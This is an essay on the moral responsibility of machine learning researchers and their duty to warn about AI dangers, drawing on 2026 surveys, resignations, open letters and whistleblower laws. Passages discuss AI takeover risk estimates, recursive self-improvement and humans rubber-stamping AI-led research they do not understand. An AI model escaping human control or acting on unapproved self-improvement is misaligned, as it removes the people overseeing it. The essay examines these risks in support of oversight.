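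Researchers who submit conference papers now routinely answer a question about harm, though it is unclear whether this has prevented any. The petitions and the executives' warnings helped get AI safety onto the White House's agenda, as did the break-in at Hugging Face, but Trump rejected the slowdown. Meanwhile, the work that worries the petitions' signers has sped up. The Future of Life Institute cites an independent report by the research group METR, which found evidence that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research had made development almost twice as fast.

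## What makes responsibility harder to assign in machine learning

Several features of machine learning could excuse its researchers, including the size of the field and their disagreement about whether AI is dangerous. Some of these features weaken the field's responsibility, while others only make it harder to carry out.

### Size and open membership

Nobody keeps a list of AI researchers. To survey them, a team at University College London had to collect names from papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports 165,226 different authors, more than a thousand for every participant at Asilomar in 1975. Some only apply AI to another science or study its effects on society. Those who answered the survey worked in 92 countries, and no licensing board can bar any of them from the field.

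The field's large size is a valid excuse when a method is easy to use. No resolution could have stopped everyone who could write face recognition software, so the field had little responsibility to prevent such software altogether. Size is a poor excuse for the most capable models, because most people who publish in the field have nothing to do with building them. Anyone who wanted to slow that work would need to persuade the leaders and senior staff of a few companies, which is difficult for other reasons.

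### Competing companies and secrecy

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) counts only five frontier AI companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. In the London survey, 77 per cent of respondents worked for universities and research organisations. But the survey covered only people who publish papers, and a company can train a leading model without publishing anything. Most respondents thought the technology industry has too big a role in setting research priorities.

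In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that can do AI research. Twenty gave a clear view on what companies would do with such systems. Ten expected companies to keep them for internal use, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances. The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a release would help competitors. Another was that computers serving customers cannot also run experiments. People who expected a release mostly thought companies would need the revenue.

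Secrecy shifts responsibility from people outside a company to its staff, since nobody else can raise the alarm. It would be unfair to blame a professor for not objecting to a model that a company had hidden. Companies can also choose to give outsiders access. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Evaluators with that much access would share some of the staff's responsibility.

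AI companies can also use competition as an excuse. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an event in October 2026 at which some participants compared the companies' situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma. On this view, everyone would be better off if nobody started recursive self-improvement, but each company does better by starting it, whatever the others do. Other participants thought the comparison was wrong.

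Who is right depends partly on how dangerous a company thinks the process is. Suppose it values success at 1, a catastrophe at −9 and carrying on as now at 0, and believes that starting has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe. If its rivals wait, starting is worth

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−9) = 1 − 10*p*

to the company, which is positive only if *p* is below 10 per cent. A company that puts the risk at 5 per cent wants to start even if everyone else waits, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A company that puts it at 20 per cent would rather wait, provided it can be sure that its rivals are waiting too.

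The values are invented, but some people inside the companies give estimates this high. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, has put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. A company that believes this can use competition as an excuse only until somebody finds a reliable way to check on rivals, and it should be helping to find one.

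### General-purpose methods

Victor Meyer could hardly have foreseen gas warfare when he described mustard gas in 1886. A researcher who finds a faster way to train AI models is in a similar position, since a hospital, an advertiser or an army could use it. This weakens backward-looking responsibility for any particular use, though it is less of an excuse for ignoring whole classes of use. Somebody who improves face recognition can easily guess that some police forces will buy it, even without knowing which ones.

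Researchers also often claim to foresee the good effects of their work. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) examines "social claims", which are statements in research papers that a method will benefit society or work well in practice. For example, papers have described face recognition as convenient and close to human performance, but an error by such a system led to the false arrest of Robert Williams.

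Kou and colleagues argue that nobody answers for such claims. They use a definition of accountability in which a person must explain their conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and may then face consequences. An engineer who seals a faulty design must answer to a licensing board, while a machine learning researcher answers to reviewers, who mostly look at how well the model scores on a standard set of test data. Patients and suspects have no chance to ask whether the promised benefit arrived. In Ehni's formula, X is responsible for Y, but there is no W to whom X must answer.

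They expect three defences from researchers and reply to each.

- Judging social effects is not a researcher's job, and experienced readers know not to take the claims seriously. Kou and colleagues reply that inexperienced people read papers too, and that researchers can do something to support a claim without becoming social scientists.
- Researchers could simply leave the claims out. The reply is that universities and funders reward useful work, so readers would assume the benefits anyway.
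- Tracing a claim to its effects is too hard, so the people who build products should worry about it. The reply is that a lack of knowledge is a reason to investigate.

The first reply is convincing. The second is weaker, because researchers are not to blame for everything that readers assume, and a paper that promised nothing would at least be honest. As for the third, Kou and colleagues leave tracing the harms to future work, so they have not shown how much damage the claims do. In Williams's case, the police also chose to rely on the system. But researchers who take credit for benefits they have not tested cannot also claim that the effects of their work are unforeseeable.

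Kou and colleagues also blame the field's habits. Researchers compete for the best score on shared tests, and reviewers tend to reject work on local problems as not general enough. Ethics reviews do little about exaggerated promises. In 2023, reviewers flagged 3.77 per cent of NeurIPS submissions for ethics review, for concerns such as bias, privacy violations and research integrity. This looks like the kind of fault Lefevere and Schliesser describe, in which people follow their community's standards but the standards are poor.

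### Open code and weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. A company that keeps them on its own servers can block a user or withdraw the model. Once the company publishes them, anyone can copy them, change them and remove the model's safeguards, and the company cannot take them back.

Most researchers in the London survey still wanted advanced AI models to be open source, although the team did not define the term. There are respectable reasons to want this. Outsiders can study a model more thoroughly if they have the weights, and publication spreads power more widely. The concentration of power was one of the most common concerns in the 25 interviews.

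People who publish a model they cannot recall are no less responsible for it, and they have to do all their checking before publication. The frequent reassessment that ACM's code asks for achieves much less once a maker can no longer withdraw the model. A gradual release, like OpenAI's with GPT-2, is one way to learn something before releasing the full model, though the smaller versions may lack the abilities that make the full one dangerous.

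### Harms with many authors

Some harms of AI have no single cause. Suppose translators in a city lose most of their work over five years because their clients use a dozen AI models, which depend on thousands of papers. If any one of those papers had never appeared, the translators would probably have lost their work anyway. The same is true of misinformation when many people produce it with many systems.

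When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, 9 per cent mentioned misinformation and 7 per cent jobs. Nearly a quarter named some form of bad use, such as crime or blind trust. The team thinks these answers reflect the familiar idea that a technology and its creators are neutral and only its users cause problems. Yet two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for the systems' real-world effects. Both views are reasonable if makers and users share the responsibility, but researchers can also easily agree that "the people who create AI systems" are responsible without counting themselves among those people.

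When a harm has thousands of small causes, there is little reason to blame any one researcher, but more reason to look at what the field could do together. The harm isn't visible in any single paper, so somebody has to measure the combined effect. Some remedies, such as marking machine-written text, also do little good if only one company adopts them. However, the field's share of responsibility is limited, because employers decide whether to replace their translators with software and governments decide how to support people who lose their jobs.

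### When AI systems do the research

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and now also directs some of its research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figure is rough because it is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

In a simple experiment, Conitzer acted as an ordinary user and asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could with the computing power available to it. After this one short instruction, the system did the whole task without his help, and it then found ways to improve the result when he asked. The new model was poor, as one would expect with so little computing power.

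A person who delegates work to an AI system is still responsible for it. An engineer who seals an assistant's drawings is responsible for the design, and a researcher who approves a model's code is in much the same position. But approval means little if the person does not understand the work. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar kind of case, people will find it even harder to contradict a system that draws on far more knowledge than they have. Under the Beijing consensus, a declaration quoted by Field and colleagues, no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval, but a company could satisfy this rule with approvals from people who do not understand what they are approving.

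So far, automation has mainly made the field's responsibility harder to carry out, but it could later weaken that responsibility. AI company staff, like the Göttingen physicists, can credibly threaten to refuse work only while they are hard to replace. One professor told Field and colleagues that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means". If companies succeed, researchers who refuse to continue will no longer slow the work much, and it will be less reasonable to hold them responsible for failing to stop it. That possibility gives researchers a reason to use their power while they still have it.

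### What researchers think about the danger

The remaining excuse is that researchers disagree about the danger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the best-known survey, from October 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new one. The table compares these two surveys with the London survey and the 25 interviews.

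| Source | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 authors from five AI conferences and a journal | The probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power | Half said 5 per cent or more |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June and July 2024 | 4,260 authors of papers on AI, of whom 3,718 answered this question | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3 per cent named existential risk, and 11 per cent malicious use |
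| Field and colleagues, August and September 2025 | 25 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits | The risks of automating AI research, compared with other risks | 20 called it one of the most severe and urgent |
| Sandle, November 2026 | AI researchers | The pace of frontier AI development | More than half favoured slowing or stopping it |

The first two results are compatible. A researcher can think that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because misinformation is already happening.

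The answers also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Grace and colleagues asked some people in which year machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others how likely this was by a given year. The first group's answers put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The combined estimate was 2047. When the team asked about occupations instead of tasks, the answer was 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave extinction or something equally bad at least a 10 per cent chance.

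In 2023, Katja Grace's team invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey about AI. Thomas Dietterich, who later signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine better than humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion, and doubted that most respondents had analysed the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace replied that it was important to find out whether most researchers thought existential risk was a concern.

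Dietterich is right that a question can make a scenario seem more likely, and that a quick guess is not a risk analysis. But respondents could answer zero, and half of them answered below 5 per cent. The assumption he objected to also looks less far-fetched than it did in 2023. Conitzer writes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that researchers are sure AI will not manage soon. The London team's question can instead understate concern, because people who worry about several things may not mention all of them.

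All these samples may be unrepresentative. The response rate in London was 7.6 per cent. Field and colleagues invited 182 people found through papers on self-improving AI, related workshops and personal contacts, so their participants had probably thought about the subject more than most researchers. The interviews are better evidence of why people hold their views than of how many hold them. Among those interviewed, academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI capabilities.

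The result from November 2026 suggests that opinion has changed. The Decoder reported that in the 2023 survey, about 35 per cent wanted slower progress, about the same share wanted faster progress, and 27 per cent were content with the current pace. A change would not be surprising given how much has happened since, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. But the comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two surveys asked similar people similar questions.

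Experts can also underestimate progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI models to score 14 per cent on a test of hard programming problems in 2026. Results published soon afterwards suggested that this was far too low.

### Does disagreement excuse inaction?

A researcher who has studied the arguments and honestly finds them weak is not negligent. But disagreement among informed colleagues is a good reason to look at the arguments, so it cannot excuse someone who never has. Dietterich wanted more funding for careful research on each risk and benefit, which is a sensible response for anyone who distrusts the surveys. Grace and colleagues also found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority.

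People can agree on some actions without agreeing on the danger. In 1975, biologists who disagreed about the risk of an experiment could still agree to use weakened bacteria. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a modern example. Its organisers, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, collected proposals for safety research and revised them after comments from dozens of researchers at universities and AI companies. But an agreement on research is much easier to reach than a halt, because hardly anyone has to give anything up.

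Agreeing on when to go ahead with recursive self-improvement is harder. At the October event, Conitzer joined a group that had to list the conditions under which it would make sense. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and dropped out. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure an AI system would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

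Conitzer thinks the members had different outcomes in mind. Some may have imagined a much better version of today's AI, which hacks computers and proves theorems. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow. A third possibility is AI that understands the world in ways people cannot. Better computer security would help with the first but do little about the third. Conitzer concludes that people do not yet know how to think clearly about these questions, and wants them to learn before anyone starts.

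This kind of disagreement does not excuse a company that goes ahead. If nobody can say what would make a process safe, that is a reason to wait. Disagreement also lets the companies with the lowest estimates of risk decide for everyone. Suppose five companies put the risk of catastrophe at 3, 8, 15, 20 and 30 per cent. With the values used earlier, the first two would start even if the other three waited, and their estimates are the most likely to be too low. The more researchers disagree, the stronger the case for a joint decision. Honest disagreement can still excuse individuals from large personal sacrifices, such as resigning over a danger they think is remote.

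### Scarce chips and few companies

In one respect, AI is easier to govern than gene editing. Any competent biologist can use CRISPR, but training a leading AI model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can afford. Conitzer's experiment produced a poor model largely for this reason. Governments can track large data centres more easily than they can track people who know a method. Scarce plasmids also helped the 1974 halt, but biologists controlled the plasmids, whereas most AI researchers don't control the chips. Scarcity therefore gives more power, and more responsibility, to governments and the companies that own the data centres than to the field as a whole.

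Better algorithms make it harder to regulate AI by limiting computing. Suppose a government requires a permit for every training run above a certain amount of computing, and the amount needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. After five years, a company could reach the level that once required a permit with 1/32 of the computing. The government could lower the threshold each year, but it would then have to monitor many more companies and eventually universities. AI systems that do research could speed up improvements in algorithms, which would make the threshold outdated sooner.

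Companies can also avoid a large training run by starting from a model whose weights somebody else has published, or by training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, which is called distillation. One person interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to keep their best models private partly to stop competitors from doing this.

Better algorithms also help the largest companies, so they may stay ahead even as everyone else reaches the level those companies had a few years earlier. In that case, a limit on chips could still slow the most advanced work. It would be much less useful against an ability that is already dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, because each year more people could afford to train a model that has it.

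## The duty to warn about one's own field

A single researcher can rarely stop a dangerous line of work, but can usually tell people about it. The duty to warn is a scientist's duty to tell the public or the government about a danger that expert knowledge reveals. People usually base this duty on having knowledge that few others have, on having helped to create the danger, or on the money and trust that scientists receive from the public. The choice of basis matters because it determines who has the duty.

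### Who has to speak

Hermann Staudinger and the Franck Report both based the duty to warn on knowledge that few others had. By this reasoning, the duty falls on anyone who knows of the danger, including people who did nothing to create it, and it ends once everyone else knows too. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI, and since then researchers have hardly needed to repeat that AI might be dangerous. But a company's staff may know how an unreleased model behaved in recent tests, so the duty now falls mainly on them.

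Another possible basis for the duty to warn is having helped create the danger. Someone who digs a hole in a footpath should put up a sign, even if passers-by could see the hole for themselves. If the duty rests on contribution, a retired pioneer of neural networks would have a stronger duty to speak than a new safety researcher who knows more about current models. But contribution can't explain why Rolin's folklorist, who had no part in the archaeologists' mistake, should point it out.

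Public funding and trust give university researchers and national academies a duty to warn, even about dangers from other disciplines. If these were the only grounds for the duty, it would not apply to privately paid company researchers, who are often the best placed to warn. Many of them trained at public expense, but what they know and what they have built are better reasons for them to speak.

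### How likely, and how serious?

Suppose a biologist suspects that a new laboratory method will start an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. If people heed a warning, they will stop using the method for a year. This would prevent the epidemic but also delay a drug that would have saved 50 lives. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, heeding the warning saves on average

10,000*p* − 50

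lives, which is positive if *p* is above 0.5 per cent. At 2 per cent, it saves 150 lives on average, although 49 out of 50 such warnings would be false alarms.

False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning. Suppose people heed half of all warnings, and each false alarm costs another 100 lives because they later ignore a true one. Issuing the warning is then worth

0.5 × (10,000*p* − 50) − 100 × (1 − *p*)

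lives, which is positive only if *p* is above about 2.5 per cent. A biologist who puts the danger at 1 per cent should therefore not go to the newspapers yet. Telling colleagues or a regulator is cheaper, and they may be able to find out whether the danger is real.

This method fails for the largest dangers. With 8 billion lives at stake instead of 10,000, the first formula sets the threshold for a warning at a probability of one in 160 million, so scientists would have to warn about almost any catastrophe they could imagine. Nobody can estimate such a small probability, so it seems sensible to also require some evidence that other experts can check. The current dispute about AI is mostly about the size of the risk rather than the threshold. Some researchers put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, which is far above any reasonable threshold, and their critics think the number is wrong.

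### Schneider and Pielke on speaking in public

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists who speak in public are in a "double ethical bind". They should include every doubt and qualification, but they also want to prevent a disaster, and for that they need attention, which is easier to get with frightening scenarios and little mention of doubt. Schneider said that each scientist has to balance being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." Critics have often left out that last sentence and presented the rest as an admission that climate scientists exaggerate.

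Giving a probability, such as "10 per cent", can help scientists keep a warning short while still expressing doubt. However, listeners may mistake a personal judgement for a measurement.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. worried about scientists who recommend policies. *The Honest Broker* (2007) describes four roles that an expert can play, using the example of a visitor asking where to eat.

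- The pure scientist hands over some research on nutrition.
- The science arbiter answers factual questions, such as which restaurant is nearest.
- The issue advocate urges the visitor to go to one particular restaurant.
- The honest broker describes all the restaurants in town and lets the visitor choose.

Pielke accepts all four roles. He objects to stealth advocacy, in which experts present a political preference as if it followed from the science.

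A warning doesn't fit any of Pielke's roles well. If a visitor is about to walk into a restaurant with a fire in the kitchen, an expert should say so without waiting for a question or first describing the alternatives. Pielke's advice is more useful after the warning, when people are deciding how to respond. An AI researcher may know better than a senator whether a company can control its models, but has no special authority on whether a pause is worth losing a lead over China. Edward Teller made a similar point well when he argued that physicists had no special right to decide how to use the bomb. His argument gives scientists a reason to separate the danger from the remedy, but no reason to keep quiet about the danger.

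### Does advocacy cost scientists trust?

Many scientists fear that public advocacy will damage their credibility. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes losing credibility with the public from losing it with other scientists. Most experiments have tested only the loss of credibility with the public.

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography and a single Facebook post by an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. The post either discussed only new evidence or called for action or a particular policy. One of the team wrote in The Conversation that Wilson seemed just as credible when he called for action, even when he wanted to cut emissions from coal power stations. He lost credibility only when he argued for building more nuclear power stations. The team published its results in 2017 and cautioned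 that it had not tested openly partisan statements.

*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how a journal's political endorsement affects trust in it and in scientists. In the summer of 2021, 4,260 Americans read about either the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in the 2020 election or its new visual design. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and requested far fewer of its articles on vaccines. They also lost some trust in scientists generally, though *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin) describes this effect as considerably smaller. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

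*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,856 Americans read about a legal march or an act of civil disobedience against oil and gas drilling. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and in others the scientist took part. Readers found the scientist no less credible for taking part than for endorsing the protest, but the scientist's involvement did not turn them against drilling either. No version included a scientist who stayed out of the matter, so the study can't show how much credibility, if any, a scientist loses by endorsing a protest.

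In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) compared how people judge activist and non-activist scientists. In their first experiment, 491 Americans read about one scientist who attended rallies and another who gave public lectures. They rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 against 5.65 on a seven-point scale) but agreed with both about equally. In the second, 636 people compared a scientist whom police had arrested for blocking trains with one who taught and did research. They rated the arrested scientist's findings less credible (6.71 against 8.15 on a scale from 0 to 10) and trusted that scientist's field less (5.13 against 5.52 out of 7).

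Thürmer and colleagues call these negative effects small but reliable. The drop in the credibility of the findings is about half a standard deviation, which is larger than "small" suggests. But each participant read about both scientists one after the other, which probably made the contrast more noticeable than it would be in a newspaper.

These experiments suggest that scientists lose little trust by describing a danger and more by proposing unpopular remedies, engaging in party politics or getting arrested, though none of the experiments was about AI. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, found that most people in most countries want scientists to engage more in policymaking. A loss of trust may still be worth accepting if the danger is grave enough.

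### From Hinton to the right to warn

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He was famous and near the end of his career, so he had less to lose than most people who might want to do the same.

Younger employees could lose a great deal. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the policy after the report and said it had never taken anyone's earned shares.

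On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies to accept four principles. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

1. Companies will not enforce agreements that forbid criticism of them over risks.
2. They will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
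3. They will support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. They will not retaliate against employees who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee might misjudge the danger and reveal a valuable secret. But without it, a company could ignore every internal report and forbid its staff to tell anyone else.

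### The resignation of September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible company, according to Chivers's *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

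Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Coxon's resignation got more attention, but Hubinger's reply may be better evidence because he runs the relevant research and was admitting something unfavourable about his own work.

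### The Hinton Lectures

In November 2026 Hinton hosted a series of public lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports him saying that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it. If he is right about his peers, Lefevere and Schliesser would blame the community for this kind of shared assumption, even though no single member was negligent.

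The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. The article's subtitle says that AI "will probably kill most of us", which drops the condition about speed and equates takeover with death. Schneider's problem therefore remains even when a speaker is careful, because other people shorten the message.

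A week later, Christiano told a podcast that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also proposed that companies stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which could take six to twelve months. Otherwise, he argues, if they later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their methods and race ahead. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view. This is open advocacy of the kind Pielke accepts, and listeners can judge the argument separately from the forecast.

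### Are the warnings advertising?

Critics had already suspected the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* of advertising their companies' products. Coxon denied that his own fears were a "marketing stunt". According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, the current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers who recorded videos for Palisade Research, a safety non-profit, also denied this about their own fears. They also said that their companies celebrated people who build new models more than people who urge caution.

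Such denials prove little alone, but people's actions can provide further evidence. Coxon gave up his job, while companies sometimes lobby against positions they take in public. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. This is a reason to distrust a company's warnings more than those of its staff.

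A warning can be both self-serving and true. *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), by the campaign group Fight for the Future, accepts that the technology is dangerous but urges lawmakers to take advice from independent experts and affected communities. Suspicion of self-interest still does harm, because people judge a warning partly by its motives. Executives who are about to sell shares are unlikely to be trusted more than climate scientists, and *There is not one public* cites a 2016 survey in which only 23 per cent of American adults thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time.

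### The mathematicians' letter

On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who were fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, they expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and asked the society to declare an emergency. They also said that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the industry.

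The letter partly answered the charge that warnings about AI are advertising. Ben Green of Oxford University, introducing it on Tao's blog, argued that mathematicians can see "independently, and very clearly" how fast AI is improving (Green, 2026, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*). The signers, who were better placed than most people outside the AI companies to judge this, reported that within three months the leading models had gone from the level of a strong student to solving several open questions at the forefront of research.

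The mathematicians' expertise covers only part of the argument. A model's proofs of hard theorems show what it can do, but not whether anybody can control it. The letter followed warnings by AI executives of a 10 per cent chance of extinction, so on that point the mathematicians were no more expert than other scientists. They also had a personal stake, since AI threatens to take over much of their work, but this gives them a reason to dislike the technology rather than to advertise it.

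Another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter. On 29 October about 300 people attended a conference on mathematics and AI at the Royal Society, and 700 more joined online. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubts that the signers had a conference in mind, although Green was one of its two conveners. An academy could also act as Pielke's honest broker by comparing what a pause, compulsory audits and the present course would each probably achieve.

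### What the law protects

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
| The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US federal law | Employees of companies with publicly traded shares | Suspected fraud against shareholders and some related offences |
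| The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of EU law |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. But it protects only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people at the company. It counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who only improves training methods gets no protection, nor does anyone who goes straight to the press. Coxon's complaint that two companies were racing would be hard to present as a specific danger.

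The European directive protects more people, including those who go public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. But it covers only breaches of the law, and a company's dangerous work can be legal.

Federal law in the United States helps employees who warn of a danger mainly when their company has misled investors, so an AI company's staff may benefit once its shares are publicly traded. However, Anthropic planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so it would be hard to accuse it of hiding that danger in general. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger even if nobody has broken a law.

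These laws cover retaliation by employers. They do not protect a professor who loses collaborators after criticising the field, and they do not require anyone to act on a report.

### Warning while continuing to build

Most of the AI company staff who issued warnings in 2026 kept their jobs. Jakub Pachocki was still helping to lead OpenAI's work as its chief scientist when he wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". He also signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

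If the duty comes from rare knowledge, a person can meet it without resigning, as long as the warning includes something outsiders don't know. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan for superintelligence meets that condition, unlike a general remark that AI carries risks. There is even a case for staying, because Coxon, having resigned, won't be able to report what Anthropic discovers next year.

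If the duty comes from having contributed to the danger, a warning alone is not enough, because someone can warn people and still go on making the danger worse. Hubinger can reply that his research is an attempt to reduce it, but a colleague who makes training more efficient cannot. People may also doubt a warning from someone whose conduct doesn't match it. Participants in Thürmer's experiments rated activist scientists as more hypocritical, although nothing in the descriptions showed them breaking their own principles. An AI developer who warns of extinction while continuing to build AI gives listeners a better reason to suspect hypocrisy.

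A scientist's duty also depends on how much power they have. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, took part in the Palisade project because he thought it was up to him and the rest of the field "to be direct". He told Reuters that companies exaggerate how far they depend on each other to slow down, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". Executives reply that one company stopping alone would achieve little, which may be true of a complete halt but is less convincing for a delay of a few months. A junior engineer may be able to do little except warn, but a chief scientist who warns that the work is going too fast helps make some of the decisions he is warning about.

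## What follows for the individual machine learning researcher

A researcher who believes the machine learning field has a duty to prevent the worst harms of its work still has to decide what to do personally. One person can't carry out a whole field's duty, and may suspect that if they turn down a dangerous project, somebody else will take it.

### "Someone else will do it"

The replaceability argument is the claim that refusing to do harmful work changes nothing because someone else will do it. Imagine that an AI company offers an engineer a three-year post making its models faster to train, which she thinks would be dangerous. If she refuses, the post stays empty for three months, and then the company hires someone who gets 95 per cent as much done. Count one month of her work as one unit. If she takes the job, the company gets 36 units in three years. If she refuses, it gets

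33 × 0.95 = 31.35

units. Her refusal costs the company 4.65 units, or about 13 per cent of what she would have done.

Refusing the work has less effect than a researcher might hope, but it does have some. Suppose three years of her work would raise the probability of a disaster that kills a million people by one in 10,000. That is 100 deaths on average, and refusing would prevent about 13 of them.

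Refusing the job could also increase the harm. If she is more careful than her replacement, each unit of her work may do less harm. If her care removes more than 13 per cent of the harm, taking the job is the less harmful choice.

In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014) gives two reasons why one scientist's refusal may matter more than it seems. First, any of the 39 influenza researchers who stopped work in 2012 could have broken the pause, and because none did, the research waited for up to a year. Second, later discoveries build on earlier ones, so a short delay in one area may delay others. The second reason fits the engineer well, since faster training speeds up every later experiment. The first involves researchers acting by agreement, which is different from one person refusing alone.

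### Complicity

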